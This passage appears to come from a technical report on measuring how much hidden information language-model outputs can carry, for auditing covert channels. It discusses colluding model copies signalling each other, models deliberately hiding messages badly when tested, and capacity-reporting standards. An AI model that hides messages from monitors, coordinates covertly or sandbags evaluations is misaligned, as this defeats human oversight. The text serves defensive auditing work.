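An entropy ceiling can settle some questions even when it is loose. In the invented audit, it is 60 times the demonstrated rate, a range that critics might call too wide to be useful. Evaluators of operating systems also used ceilings that were too high, but the effect of other programs, which they ignored, was a factor of four at most. The audit's ceiling still rules out the theft of a terabyte through the coding agent, for example, whatever encoding the agent uses, although it can't rule out the theft of a key. Reporting both the ceiling and the demonstrated rate also shows how much remains unknown.

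The demonstrated rate depends heavily on the tester's skill. A weak team may find 1 bit where a strong team would find 20, and a developer who wants a low number has no incentive to hire the strong team. A shared set of encoders and decoders would make results comparable, but developers might then train their models or defences against that set. Auditors could guard against this by keeping some encoders secret and adding new ones each year, while still running the old ones for comparison. Gligor similarly rejected undocumented covert-channel search methods that evaluators could not repeat on test cases they chose.

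Some kinds of harm require only one bit of communication. For example, copies of a model that already shared a plan might need only a signal to start. No realistic limit on capacity would prevent that, and Metere points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Capacity limits can do more against plans that the copies still have to work out together, since these require more communication. To estimate how much communication a dangerous task requires, a developer could let models attempt it in a closed test while passing each other only a fixed number of readable bits, and lower that number until they fail.

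The amount of text a model reads at once also matters for such plans. If text can hide 2 bits per kilobyte, a model that reads 100 kilobytes can receive at most 200 hidden bits, while one that reads a million tokens, or about four megabytes, can receive at most 8,000. An auditor who reports only bits per answer would miss this fortyfold difference.

Models might also deliberately hide messages badly when they detect a test, which would lower the demonstrated rate without making them any safer. The auditor can train a copy of the model to hide messages, since training may remove deliberate underperformance. Such training worked quickly on Qwen in tests by Schulz and colleagues. It might not work on a model that deliberately resists it, so a low rate after training is only a lower bound.

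A model has less opportunity to manipulate the entropy ceiling, because the auditor can calculate it from logged answers to real users instead of answers written for a test. The auditor still has to use probabilities that don't depend on a payload.

If regulators or customers rewarded low capacity ceilings, developers might make their models less varied. Lowering the temperature would reduce the ceiling, but users who want ten ideas for a story would get ten similar ones. Efforts to close covert channels have had similar drawbacks before. Moskowitz and Kang describe a database in which every user must approve an update, so one user can signal to another by refusing. Random refusals by the other users would disguise the signal. If each user refuses 10% of the time and there are 13 others, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, but an honest update takes nearly five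 attempts on average instead of one.

Developers can avoid much of this drawback if the target is something other than the entropy ceiling. In the invented audit, recording seeds reduced the limit for a tampered server from 300 bits to 10 without changing any answer. An auditor can also publish a measure of variety next to the capacity figures, so readers can see when a developer has lowered the ceiling by making answers less varied. When the model is the sender, however, there is no equally harmless way to lower the ceiling, and any target would have to allow for the variety that users need.

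### What a report would have to state

Two competent auditors could examine the same model and publish figures that differ a hundredfold without either making a mistake. To make their results comparable, they would have to state at least eight things. The right-hand column gives example entries for the invented audit.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | which features of the output count | the final text, including its length and order, but not timing or tool calls |
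| Access | what the auditor, sender and receiver can see or control | the auditor has the weights and seeds; the sender and receiver share a key |
| Units | bits per token, per answer or per kilobyte | 300 bits per 500-token answer, or 0.6 bits per token |
| Prompts | their source, number and selection | 1,000 general instructions drawn at random from a named collection |
| Decoding settings | temperature, truncation, seeds, chips and software | temperature 1, no truncation, recorded seeds, same chip for replay |
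| Estimator | the formula, any correction and any threshold | summed token entropies; for replay, the score at which a token counts as admissible |
| Baseline | what the result is compared with | answers with no payload, the previous release and a named sentinel |
| Interval | statistical uncertainty and the spread between answers | 300 ± 12 bits at 95% confidence; 1% of answers above 900 bits |

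The auditor's access probably causes the largest differences between estimates. An auditor who has the seeds and considers only a tampered server as the sender would report 10 bits, while one who considers the model itself as the sender would report 300. Both would be right, but a reader who saw only the two numbers might conclude that one model was 30 times safer than the other.

An audit report that gives a replay ceiling would need to name the chip and software on each side, because they strongly affected the noise in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. If the report left out the hardware, no one could reproduce the ceiling. Evaluators in the 1990s similarly had to record a machine's memory because it changed their timings.

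For planted messages, the auditor should also state the message length and the share of messages that arrived intact, since an average rate doesn't show whether a whole message can get through.

The choice of texts can also change the result. Dimgba and Williams began with 160 ordinary answers, but only 104 could carry a working message with all three methods they tested. Their main comparisons use those 104, which they say don't represent ordinary traffic. An auditor who planted messages only in suitable answers would overstate the average rate for all answers. Dimgba and Williams also checked that every message was readable before applying a defence, so that they wouldn't credit the defence for messages the encoder had failed to embed.

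Finally, the auditor should run the same estimator on answers that contain no payload. Ghanem proposes using these controls to set the alarm threshold instead of treating the estimated number of bits as accurate, because neural estimators are biased on small samples. Two auditors with different estimators can each report how far their result exceeds what their estimator gives for payload-free answers. They should then be able to agree on whether the result needs explaining, even though they may still disagree about the number of bits.
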